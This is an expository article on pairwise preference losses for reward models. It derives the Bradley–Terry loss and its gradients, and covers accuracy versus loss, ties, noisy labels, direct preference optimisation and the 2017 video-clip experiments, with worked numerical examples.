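# Pairwise preference losses in reward modelling

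## From two scores to a loss

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. A higher score is a prediction that people would think better of the response. Developers of language models build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, although most people can recognise one. They collect human judgements, fit a network to them, and use the network where asking people every time would cost too much.

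Usually, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A pairwise preference loss (pairwise loss for short) is the penalty that trains the network on such choices. It converts the difference between the network's scores for the two responses into a predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first, and it grows as that prediction gets further from the actual choice. One version follows from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this version the default objective for this kind of training.

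Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common way to build a reward model, by adding a small linear layer, called the head, to a language model. The head maps the model's internal representation at the last token of the response to one number.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that it obtains higher scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with summaries of Reddit posts. The quantity they maximised was

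$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the language model in training and $\pi_0$ the same model before reinforcement learning began. The second term charges the model for drifting away from its starting point, at a price set by $\beta$, because the reward model has only ever seen text of a certain kind and its scores for very different text deserve little trust. With this method a model of 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that annotators preferred to the human-written reference 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times as large managed 43%.

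The other use involves no further training. In best-of-n sampling, a developer samples several responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Why annotators compare

A rating from 1 to 7 carries more information than a choice between two responses, but each annotator uses the scale differently. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) models the value that annotator $A$ sees in a response as $r(x,y) + b(x,y,A)$, the true value plus a personal bias. If an annotator is equally lenient towards every response, $b$ is constant and shifts all of their ratings. It cancels when they compare two responses, because they weigh $r(x,y_1) + b$ against $r(x,y_2) + b$. When the bias differs between the responses, only that difference affects the comparison.

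Stiennon and colleagues chose comparisons over ratings for their training data, citing other work in support, but did not test the choice themselves. An argument from search engines also supports using comparisons. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) observed that a list of search results only needs an order, and that predicting each document's relevance grade solves "an unnecessarily hard problem".

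Ratings can still be converted into pairs. Burges and colleagues had documents graded from 1 to 5 and trained on pairs with different grades. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared a regression loss, which fits the ratings themselves, with a loss over all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs among a document's $N$ human-rated summaries. Comparisons alone cannot be converted back into ratings, because two bad responses can be ranked just as two good ones can. To measure the absolute quality of their summaries, Stiennon and colleagues used a seven-point scale. Their largest RLHF model received the top score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the human-written references.

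People also disagree when they compare responses. In the same project, annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of the pairs in a test subset, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Because people disagree this often, a model of preferences has to predict how often they will choose a response, not just which response is better.

### A probability from the gap

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone addressed this problem in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), using the example of people judging which of two handwriting specimens is better. A judge's reaction to each specimen varies from one occasion to the next, so the better specimen usually wins, but not always. If the variation follows a bell curve, the chance that one specimen wins depends on the difference between the average reactions to the two.

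Bradley and Terry wrote down a different formula for the same situation, one that Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s for the results of tournaments. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. Early applications came mostly from food technology, marketing research and sport, according to Bradley's *Paired Comparisons*.

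To use the formula with a neural network one needs strengths that are always positive, while the output of a linear head can be any number. Setting $p = e^{r}$ takes care of that. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the prompt $x$, with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

The middle step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_1}$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero and approaches 0 as $z$ decreases and 1 as $z$ increases. The result depends only on the difference between the two scores.

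Thurstone's approach gives nearly the same formula. Sun and colleagues show that if the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution, the probability of choosing $y_1$ is exactly $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the cumulative normal curve, which has much the same shape, replaces the sigmoid. They attribute the preference for the sigmoid to mathematical convenience and a better fit to data. They also note that the randomness need not come from differences between annotators, since one can derive the same formula from fixed scores and a random contest. Because different assumptions lead to the same formula, a good fit does not show why people disagree. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects further derivations.

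### The loss, and one pair in numbers

Take a dataset of $N$ pairs, and in each pair call the response that the annotator preferred the chosen one and the other the rejected one. Write $\Delta$ for the score gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The model gives each label the probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ and, if the labels are independent, it gives the whole dataset the product of these probabilities. Maximum likelihood says: pick the network weights that make the product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

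$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\Delta_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_i}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, also called the logistic loss. Papers print it in either form. Lambert warns that the logarithm has to come before the average, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. For example, if the model raises the probability of one badly predicted label from 0.001 to 0.01, the average probability hardly changes, but the loss on that pair falls by 2.3. That is more than the total reduction the model could get by perfecting its predictions on several pairs it already predicts well.

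Burges and colleagues brought this loss to neural networks in 2005, in a system for ranking search results named RankNet, and Stiennon and colleagues trace their own reward modelling to that field. RankNet's version was slightly more general. It let the target be any probability $\bar{P}$ that the first item should come out ahead (a soft label), with the cross-entropy loss

$$-\bar{P}\log P - (1-\bar{P})\log(1-P)$$

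in which $P$ is the predicted probability. With a target of 1 this collapses to $-\log P$, the formula above. Targets in between are useful for ties.

For example, a reward model gives two summaries the scores 2.0 and 0.5, a difference of 1.5 in favour of the first. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5}) = 0.82$. If the annotator does, the loss is $-\log 0.82 = 0.20$. If the annotator picks the second summary, it becomes the chosen response and the score difference becomes $-1.5$. The model gave this outcome a probability of 0.18, so the loss is 1.70.

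The two losses differ by 1.5, which is the gap between the two scores. The same holds for any pair: if a model scores two responses $d$ points apart, its loss is $d$ higher when the label disagrees with the scores than when it agrees. The gap is also the log odds that the higher-scored response is the better one, according to the model. Here $e^{1.5}$ is about 4.5, so the model gives the first summary odds of about 4.5 to 1. Stiennon and colleagues describe the score of a single summary as the log odds that it is the better one, but strictly, only a difference between two scores has that meaning.

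Statisticians normally apply the Bradley–Terry model to a small field of competitors who meet many times. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public arena in which 130 language models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one pair, so $N$ responses come with only $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating a separate strength for each response would take at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. The method still works because the network computes every score from the text with the same weights, instead of storing a separate number for each response, so what it learns from one pair also applies to others. Sun and colleagues prove that, for small networks that read fixed numerical summaries of the text, the estimated score differences converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true reward function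 is smooth enough and the training comes close to the best fit.

### How hard each pair pushes

Training changes the scores in small steps, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap gives the direction and size of each step:

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -(1 - \sigma(\Delta)) = -\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The minus sign means that a wider gap always lowers the loss. The size, $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, is the probability the model had assigned to the wrong outcome. Each pair pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down with equal force, though the effect on the network's weights is more complicated.

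| Score gap | Probability given to the label | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.993 |

A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap has almost no further influence on training. A pair with equal scores gets half of the maximum gradient, and *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) notes that the scores of two such documents still move apart if their labels differ. For a pair in the wrong order, the size of the gradient approaches 1 as the error grows, so the loss becomes close to a straight line. Burges and colleagues expected this to cope better with noisy labels than a quadratic penalty, whose gradient would keep increasing with the error. The protection is only partial, because the loss does not distinguish a confident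 mistake by the model from a careless click by the annotator, and both receive nearly the full gradient.

When the network already orders a pair correctly, the gradient shrinks as the score gap widens but never reaches zero, because a predicted probability of 1 would require an infinite gap. If the network can order every training pair correctly, it can always lower the loss by doubling all its scores, so no finite set of scores minimises it. Real labels conflict enough to limit the scores, but a large network can memorise even conflicting labels if each pair is labelled only once. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

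### Loss and accuracy

People usually want to know a reward model's pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the chosen response has the higher score. Gradient descent cannot train for accuracy directly, because accuracy only counts the pairs in the right order. If the gap between a pair's scores moves from −0.10 to −0.05, the pair is still in the wrong order, so accuracy does not change and its derivative is zero. Accuracy changes only when a gap crosses zero, where it jumps and has no derivative. Burges describes the quality measures of search engines as flat or discontinuous everywhere for the same reason, and the *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* gives this difficulty as the reason that field uses substitute objectives.

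The Bradley–Terry loss is such a substitute. Burges calls it a smooth, convex approximation to the number of pairwise errors (convex in the scores). Every pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and no pair has a negative loss, so the share of pairs in the wrong order is at most the mean loss divided by 0.69. For example, a mean loss of 0.20 guarantees an accuracy of at least 71%.

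The guarantee is loose, and one model can have the higher accuracy while another has the lower loss. Suppose a test set has three pairs. One model gives each pair a gap of 0.1. Its accuracy is 100%, but its mean loss is 0.64, barely better than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score. Another model gives gaps of 3, 3 and −0.1. It gets one pair wrong, so its accuracy is 67%, but its mean loss is 0.28. In ordinary training the two measures tend to improve together, and Burges and colleagues saw both the pairwise errors and the average loss fall more or less steadily on their training data. The conflict matters in practice when someone has to choose between two finished models or decide when to stop training.

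The right measure depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, and that predicting probabilities that match real frequencies is harder than the task requires. This is correct for best-of-n sampling, because the same response is picked however the scale is stretched, as long as the order stays the same. The model with the three tiny gaps therefore works perfectly for this use.

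RLHF with a penalty for drifting is another matter. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result, that the language model which maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The scores sit in an exponent, so their size matters as well as their order. Take two responses that were equally likely before training, with $\beta = 1$. A gap of 0.1 makes the better one 1.1 times as likely as the other. A gap of 3 makes it 20 times as likely. A developer could compensate for uniformly small gaps with a smaller $\beta$, but no choice of $\beta$ repairs a scale with stretches in some places and squeezes in others. Sun and colleagues themselves name optimisation by sampling as a setting where the order is enough, and the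 argument should probably stay there.

Disagreement between annotators also limits accuracy, however well the model is trained. If 82% of annotators prefer one response, a perfect reward model will still disagree with 18% of the labels on pairs like that, and its mean loss on them will be 0.47. A test accuracy between 70% and 80% may mean a mediocre model or hard pairs, and one needs the annotators' agreement rate to know which.

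### What the labels cannot fix

Adding 100 to both scores in the worked pair leaves the gap at 1.5, so the probability and the loss stay the same. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. They show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and lead RLHF to the same language model. Such a shift also doesn't change which response best-of-n sampling selects.

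This freedom to shift each prompt's scores can mislead anyone who reads a score on its own. A 3.0 for an answer about medication and a 1.0 for a poem do not mean that the answer is better, and the loss gives no basis for a rule such as "discard everything below zero". Training still produces some level for each prompt, since the same weights score every prompt, but the labels provide no check on it. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. That fixes one constant for the whole dataset but does not change the prompts' levels relative to one another. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would constrain those relative levels. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for a different reason. Under their assumptions, the quality differences in these pairs are larger on average, so annotators make fewer mistakes.

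Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, depends on this same cancellation. They solve the formula for $\pi^*$ above for the score and get $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the gap. What remains is the Bradley–Terry loss with a ratio of model probabilities in place of the score:

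$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

for a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$. A developer can minimise this over the language model $\pi$ directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each pair again pushes in proportion to how wrong the implied preference is. In the authors' experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

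### What the loss assumes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model and says that they often fail in practice. The model assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, that only the difference between two numbers matters, and that the labels are independent, with no effects of particular annotators.

The third is strict because two preference rates can determine another. If annotators choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, each rate corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. Score gaps add, so the odds multiply, and the model must give A over C odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If the true figure is 55% or 90%, no set of scores can match all three rates.

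Suppose the labels are not transitive and rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Each response is then chosen once and rejected once. Training settles where all three scores are equal, because the derivative's upward and downward pushes on each score cancel there. The loss is then 0.69 per pair, and the scores reflect none of the three preferences.

Disagreement between annotators can produce the same result. If half of them always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one, the labels split evenly and the best gap between the two scores is zero. The reward model then gives both answers the same score, even though every annotator had a firm opinion.

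Recent work loosens the assumption that each response has one fixed score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a response's quality as uncertain and recovers the Bradley–Terry model as a special case under particular distributional assumptions. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) deals with reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Because the reasoning is randomly sampled, the judgement can vary between runs. The likelihood therefore has to account for every line of reasoning the model might have written, which the short formula with one score difference per pair does not do.

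### Several objectives

One answer to the single number is to use more than one. A developer can ask annotators separate questions about a pair, such as which response is more helpful and which is safer, and give each quality (each objective) its own score $r_k$ and its own labels $D_k$. The loss for objective $k$ is the one already derived:

$$L_k = -\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D_k} \log \sigma\left(r_k(x, y_c) - r_k(x, y_r)\right).$$

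Which response counts as chosen now depends on whether the comparison is about helpfulness or safety. An answer that explains exactly how to pick a lock may be chosen in the helpfulness data and rejected in the safety data. These two labels would push a single score in opposite directions, but here each label applies to a separate score.

There are two ways to train the scores. Separate networks can each minimise their own $L_k$. Or one network with a head for each objective can minimise a weighted sum,

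$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k.$$

The weights $w_k$ determine which errors most affect the shared layers. The losses can also be of different kinds. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines a Bradley–Terry head with scores for several objectives, and argues that reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers a bound on the number of misordered pairs. A low pairwise loss does not guarantee a low squared error, because adding a constant to every score does not change the pairwise loss but can make the squared error arbitrarily large.

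Reinforcement learning still needs one number per response, so the scores have to be combined afterwards, and the properties of the loss affect the result. An objective on which annotators nearly always agree will tend to have wide score gaps, and in a plain sum it will outweigh an objective on which they often differ, whether or not anyone considers it more important. The unknown constants for each prompt are harmless in a weighted sum, since they only add up to another constant. They do matter for a rule that uses one score first and switches to another below some threshold, and the pairwise labels provide no information about where to set that threshold.

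## Ties and mistaken labels in the 2017 video-clip experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind fitted reward models to comparisons of video clips. They wanted to train software agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. An annotator watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The agent kept practising while the reward model kept training on the comparisons collected so far.

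The reward model in these experiments predicts a reward $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for every time step $t$, from what the agent observed and what it did. The score of a clip is the sum of these rewards:

$$r(\text{clip}) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t).$$

The calculation is then the same as for text. The sum lets the agent receive a reward at every step, even though annotators judged only whole clips. Behaviour that appears often in chosen clips receives higher rewards.

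These clips generally began in different situations, whereas two responses to one prompt share a starting point. Comparing the clips therefore gives some evidence about whether one situation is better than another, which comparing responses to the same prompt cannot. The comparisons still cannot determine the rewards' overall level, because adding the same amount to every step's reward raises both clips' sums equally. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

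The loss on a pair is RankNet's cross-entropy with a soft label. The target is 1 if the annotator chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ if they called a tie. Christiano and colleagues left out the pairs marked "can't tell". If $\Delta$ is now the first score minus the second, the derivative of a tie's loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12$. Training on a tie therefore moves unequal scores closer together, but the size of its gradient stays below ½, while that of a decisive label can approach 1.

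### What the agents learned

The main tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure how well it had learned the task. The annotators were mostly contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. For comparison, the researchers also used a synthetic annotator, a program that always selected the clip with the higher true reward.

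On the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward, and agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than that agent. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot. Human labels did clearly better there, apparently because annotators were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

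The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Breakout and SpaceInvaders they improved a lot but did not match it. The 5,500 human comparisons collected for each game usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as a synthetic set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling may explain the difference. They plotted only one run for each task with human labels, so small differences in those results don't mean much.

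The researchers also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed, and supplied the labels themselves. Training the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Training a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg took another 800 comparisons.

### Comparisons against regression

Christiano and colleagues then tested six ablations, removing or replacing parts of the method and using synthetic labels throughout. In one, they trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward by minimising the squared error. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, even though they provide less information than the true totals. The researchers attribute this to the wide variation in the size of the rewards, which makes regression difficult, while a comparison only requires the model to predict which total is larger.

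On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The researchers had already clipped the rewards in these games, so the regression in effect predicted only their sign, and large differences in scale could not cause problems. The ablation therefore supports using comparisons even when perfect ratings are available, but mainly when rewards vary widely in scale. Because a program supplied the numbers, the ablation could not test the main reason for asking people to compare: they gave more consistent comparisons than scores.

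Two other ablations changed how the researchers collected labels. In one, they gathered all the comparisons at the start, and the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally went on and on. In the other, they replaced clips with single frames on the robot tasks, and would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

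### Allowing for random answers

An annotator who presses the wrong key can do so on an easy pair as well as a hard one. The Bradley–Terry model has no room for this, because it predicts that mistakes disappear as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. In the other 90% they follow the usual formula. A random answer favours each clip half of the time, so the predicted probability of the label becomes

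$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05,$$

with $\Delta$ again the score of the chosen clip minus the score of the rejected one.

With the allowance for mistaken labels, the probability of a label cannot fall below 0.05, however badly the scores disagree with it, so the loss on one pair cannot exceed $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$. If the model puts a pair in the wrong order by a score gap of 5, the ordinary loss is 5.01. With the allowance, the probability of the label is $0.9 \times 0.0067 + 0.05 = 0.056$, and the loss is 2.88.

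The effect on training is larger than those two numbers suggest, because what moves the scores is the slope of the loss. With the allowance, the push on each score is

$$\frac{0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))}{0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)+0.05}.$$

At a gap of −5, the gradient's magnitude is 0.11, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary loss. The magnitude peaks at about 0.63, when the gap is roughly −1.5, and falls towards zero as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. A label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore has little effect on training, as if the annotator had made a mistake.

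That assumption is useful if the model is right, but harmful if the model is confident but wrong, because the labels that could correct it then have little influence. Christiano and colleagues report that the allowance for mistaken labels helped in early experiments, but none of their six ablations removes it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers, also starts from the idea that no label is completely reliable. It leaves the prediction alone and changes the target. Instead of 1, the target for the chosen response becomes $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.05:

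$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The push is now $(1-\varepsilon) - \sigma(\Delta)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it reaches zero at a gap of $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Beyond that gap it is negative, so training pulls the scores back together.

| Score gap | Push, ordinary loss | Push, 10% random answers | Push, label smoothing with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
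| 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 | −0.043 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

The two remedies treat pairs with equal scores alike but differ when the gap between scores is large. Label smoothing is the better choice for someone worried about overconfident scores, because it stops the scores from growing without limit when the network can order every training pair correctly, which the allowance does not do. The allowance is the better choice for someone worried about careless annotators, because smoothing does little about a mislabelled pair. At a gap of −5, the smoothed loss is still 4.76 and its push 0.94, so a careless click on an easy pair has nearly its full effect.

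### Why half a win is a crude tie

Counting a tie as half a win for each side is a common shortcut outside reward modelling too, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes its use in chatbot rankings. The shortcut loses information. If four out of ten annotators prefer the first of two answers and six call a tie, the first answer gets seven points out of ten. It gets the same score if seven annotators prefer it and three prefer the second. The loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85 in both cases, although in the first case nobody preferred the second answer.

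A half-and-half label can also arise when the annotator hasn't called the pair a tie. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the 2017 loss to train a reward model for an agent in a maze, with GPT-4 as the annotator. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever of two attempts came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. It called the two attempts equal only 1% of the time, so most of the half-and-half labels must have come from pairs where its choice flipped with the order.

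The resulting reward model predicted "equal" far too often. It did so for 80% of the pairs labelled equal, but only 39% of its "equal" predictions matched the label. When it predicted a clear preference, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it identified only about half of the pairs that had one. Nait El Barj and Sautory consider this tendency useful because it filters out noise in GPT-4's labels.

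Forcing annotators to choose doesn't avoid the problem. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had to pick one of two chatbot responses. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. One response is still labelled as preferred, although ten reward models trained on the dataset gave the pair an average reward gap of 0.0027.

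### Ties as a third outcome

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1967 to predict three outcomes. Their model has a threshold parameter $\theta \ge 1$, and a larger $\theta$ makes ties more likely. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, for two responses with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + \theta e^{r_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}{(e^{r_1} + \theta e^{r_2})(\theta e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})}.$$

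Swapping the two scores in the first formula gives the probability that $y_2$ wins. When $\theta = 1$, ties have probability zero and the model reduces to the ordinary one.

When $\theta = 5$ and the two responses have equal scores, the exponentials cancel, so the first response wins with probability $1/(1+5) = 1/6$ and loses with the same probability. A tie has probability $24/36 = 2/3$. If the first response scores 2 points more, the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss become about 60%, 38% and 3%.

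Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by $e^{r_1}$ gives $\sigma(r_1 - r_2 - \log\theta)$, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes as the Bradley–Terry curve shifted sideways by the logarithm of the threshold parameter. For decisive labels, the model therefore uses the ordinary loss with a margin, a number subtracted from the gap inside the sigmoid, so the scores must differ by more to reach the same loss. With $\theta = 5$ the margin is 1.61. If two responses have equal scores and the annotator prefers one, the push is 0.83 instead of 0.50. The larger push makes sense because an annotator who could have called a tie and didn't has probably seen a real difference.

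For a tie, the derivative of the loss is the predicted probability of winning minus that of losing. It is zero at equal scores, as it is with the half-and-half label, and with $\theta = 5$ the two derivatives are about the same size for small gaps. For large gaps it approaches 1 rather than 0.5, so when an annotator calls two responses equal and the model has scored them far apart, the correction is about twice as strong as with the half-and-half label.

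Liu and colleagues also calculate the error that results when the three-outcome model is true but a developer ignores it. They assume that annotators who see no difference, but have to choose, pick at random. Training with the ordinary loss then underestimates the gap. With $\theta = 5$, a true gap of 0.5 is estimated as 0.28, a gap of 2 as 1.3 and a gap of 10 as 9.0. Splitting ties evenly gives the same result, since random choices also average out to half a win each.

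The distortion does not change how the responses are ranked, so it affects RLHF but not best-of-n sampling. It shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. If two responses are equally likely before training and $\beta = 1$, a gap of 2 should make the better one 7.4 times as likely as the other, but a fitted gap of 1.3 makes it only 3.7 times as likely. The assumption that undecided annotators choose at random is optimistic. If they tend to pick the longer response, their answers would also teach the reward model to prefer longer responses.

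The experiments are less convincing than the mathematics. Liu and colleagues first corrected for the bias while training a language model on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimisation, and measured how often its implied scores ordered test pairs correctly. Accuracy rose from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% with $\theta = 5$, the best value they tried. But the model had only 160 million parameters, and its accuracy without the correction was close to chance. Because the bias does not change the order, removing it cannot by itself explain the gain, so the correction must have helped training in some other way. They also compared corrected and uncorrected versions of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using two other language models as judges. The corrected version won 56% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as judge and 54% with Qwen2.

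To test actual tie labels, Liu and colleagues had the same two models mark which HH-RLHF pairs were equally good. Llama found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs, and Qwen found 3,553. Both counts are very low for a threshold parameter of 5, which implies that even pairs with a reward gap of 2 should tie 38% of the time. The three-outcome loss helped more as they raised the share of ties in the training data, but they had no tie labels from people, which they call the main limitation of their work.

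In another field, *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) tested several ways of handling ties when ranking algorithms, including a three-outcome model that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970. Davidson's model did unexpectedly poorly compared with simple rules, such as counting a tie as half a win for each algorithm. A developer whose data contains few ties probably loses little by splitting them this way.

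Tie-aware losses have since spread to video generation. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, say they train a reward model for generated videos with the Bradley–Terry model with ties. Their training pairs include comparisons of real videos with generated ones, which are easy to tell apart, and they found that under this loss the model kept widening the score gaps on these pairs by exploiting superficial flaws. They therefore capped the gap on easy pairs at a running average of the gaps on hard ones, so an easy pair that reaches the cap no longer affects training.

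With the cap, the model agreed with human labels on 72.2% of a public test set that includes ties, compared with 62.2% without it. This comparison doesn't measure the value of modelling ties, because both versions were meant to model them. However, the total loss that Cheng and colleagues print is the ordinary logistic loss with capped gaps, and the three-outcome formula appears only in an appendix. Ties seem to remain difficult, since the model's accuracy was 86.6% on the same test set with ties removed.

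### Learning which labels to trust

The 10% allowance gives every annotator and every pair the same error rate. A newer approach estimates how useful each training pair is. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, keep the Bradley–Terry loss but multiply the loss of pair $i$ by a weight $w_i \ge 0$:

$$L = \sum_i w_i \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_i}\right).$$

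To find the weights, they need a second, smaller set of pairs whose labels they trust. They start with every weight at 1 and train a reward model for a while. Then they calculate how the loss on the trusted pairs would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more or less, which requires taking derivatives through the training process. They raise the weights of the pairs that helped, lower the others and continue training.

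Their main training set contained 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with the ties removed. In one test the trusted set consisted of 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and code, with labels from qualified annotators or from checking the answers. On another 6,796 such pairs, a reward model trained without weights had a loss of 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every response the same score. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct label rose from 52% to 57%.

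Not all of that gain comes from spotting bad labels, since a correct label on a poem may also get a low weight because it doesn't help with mathematics. Driss and colleagues isolated the noise better in a test that mixed ordinary human data with varying proportions of 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. The flagged comparisons could harm the reward model, especially when they made up a large share of the data. The learned weights undid the damage in almost all cases, and the weights of the flagged pairs gradually fell as they were learned.

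The method takes a lot of computation, but the most demanding part can be done on a small model. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved reward models of up to 7 billion. Trusted data is scarcer than computation, and a developer could also just train on it. Driss and colleagues tested a range of totals of trusted pairs and got the lowest test loss by using 250 pairs to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data. They also saw the weights overfit in one experiment, where the first few adjustments improved the test loss but later ones improved the fit only to the trusted pairs. Four of the seven authors are affiliated with Arena, which supplied most of the data, so an independent replication on other preference data would be valuable.

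## Rankings of several responses in InstructGPT

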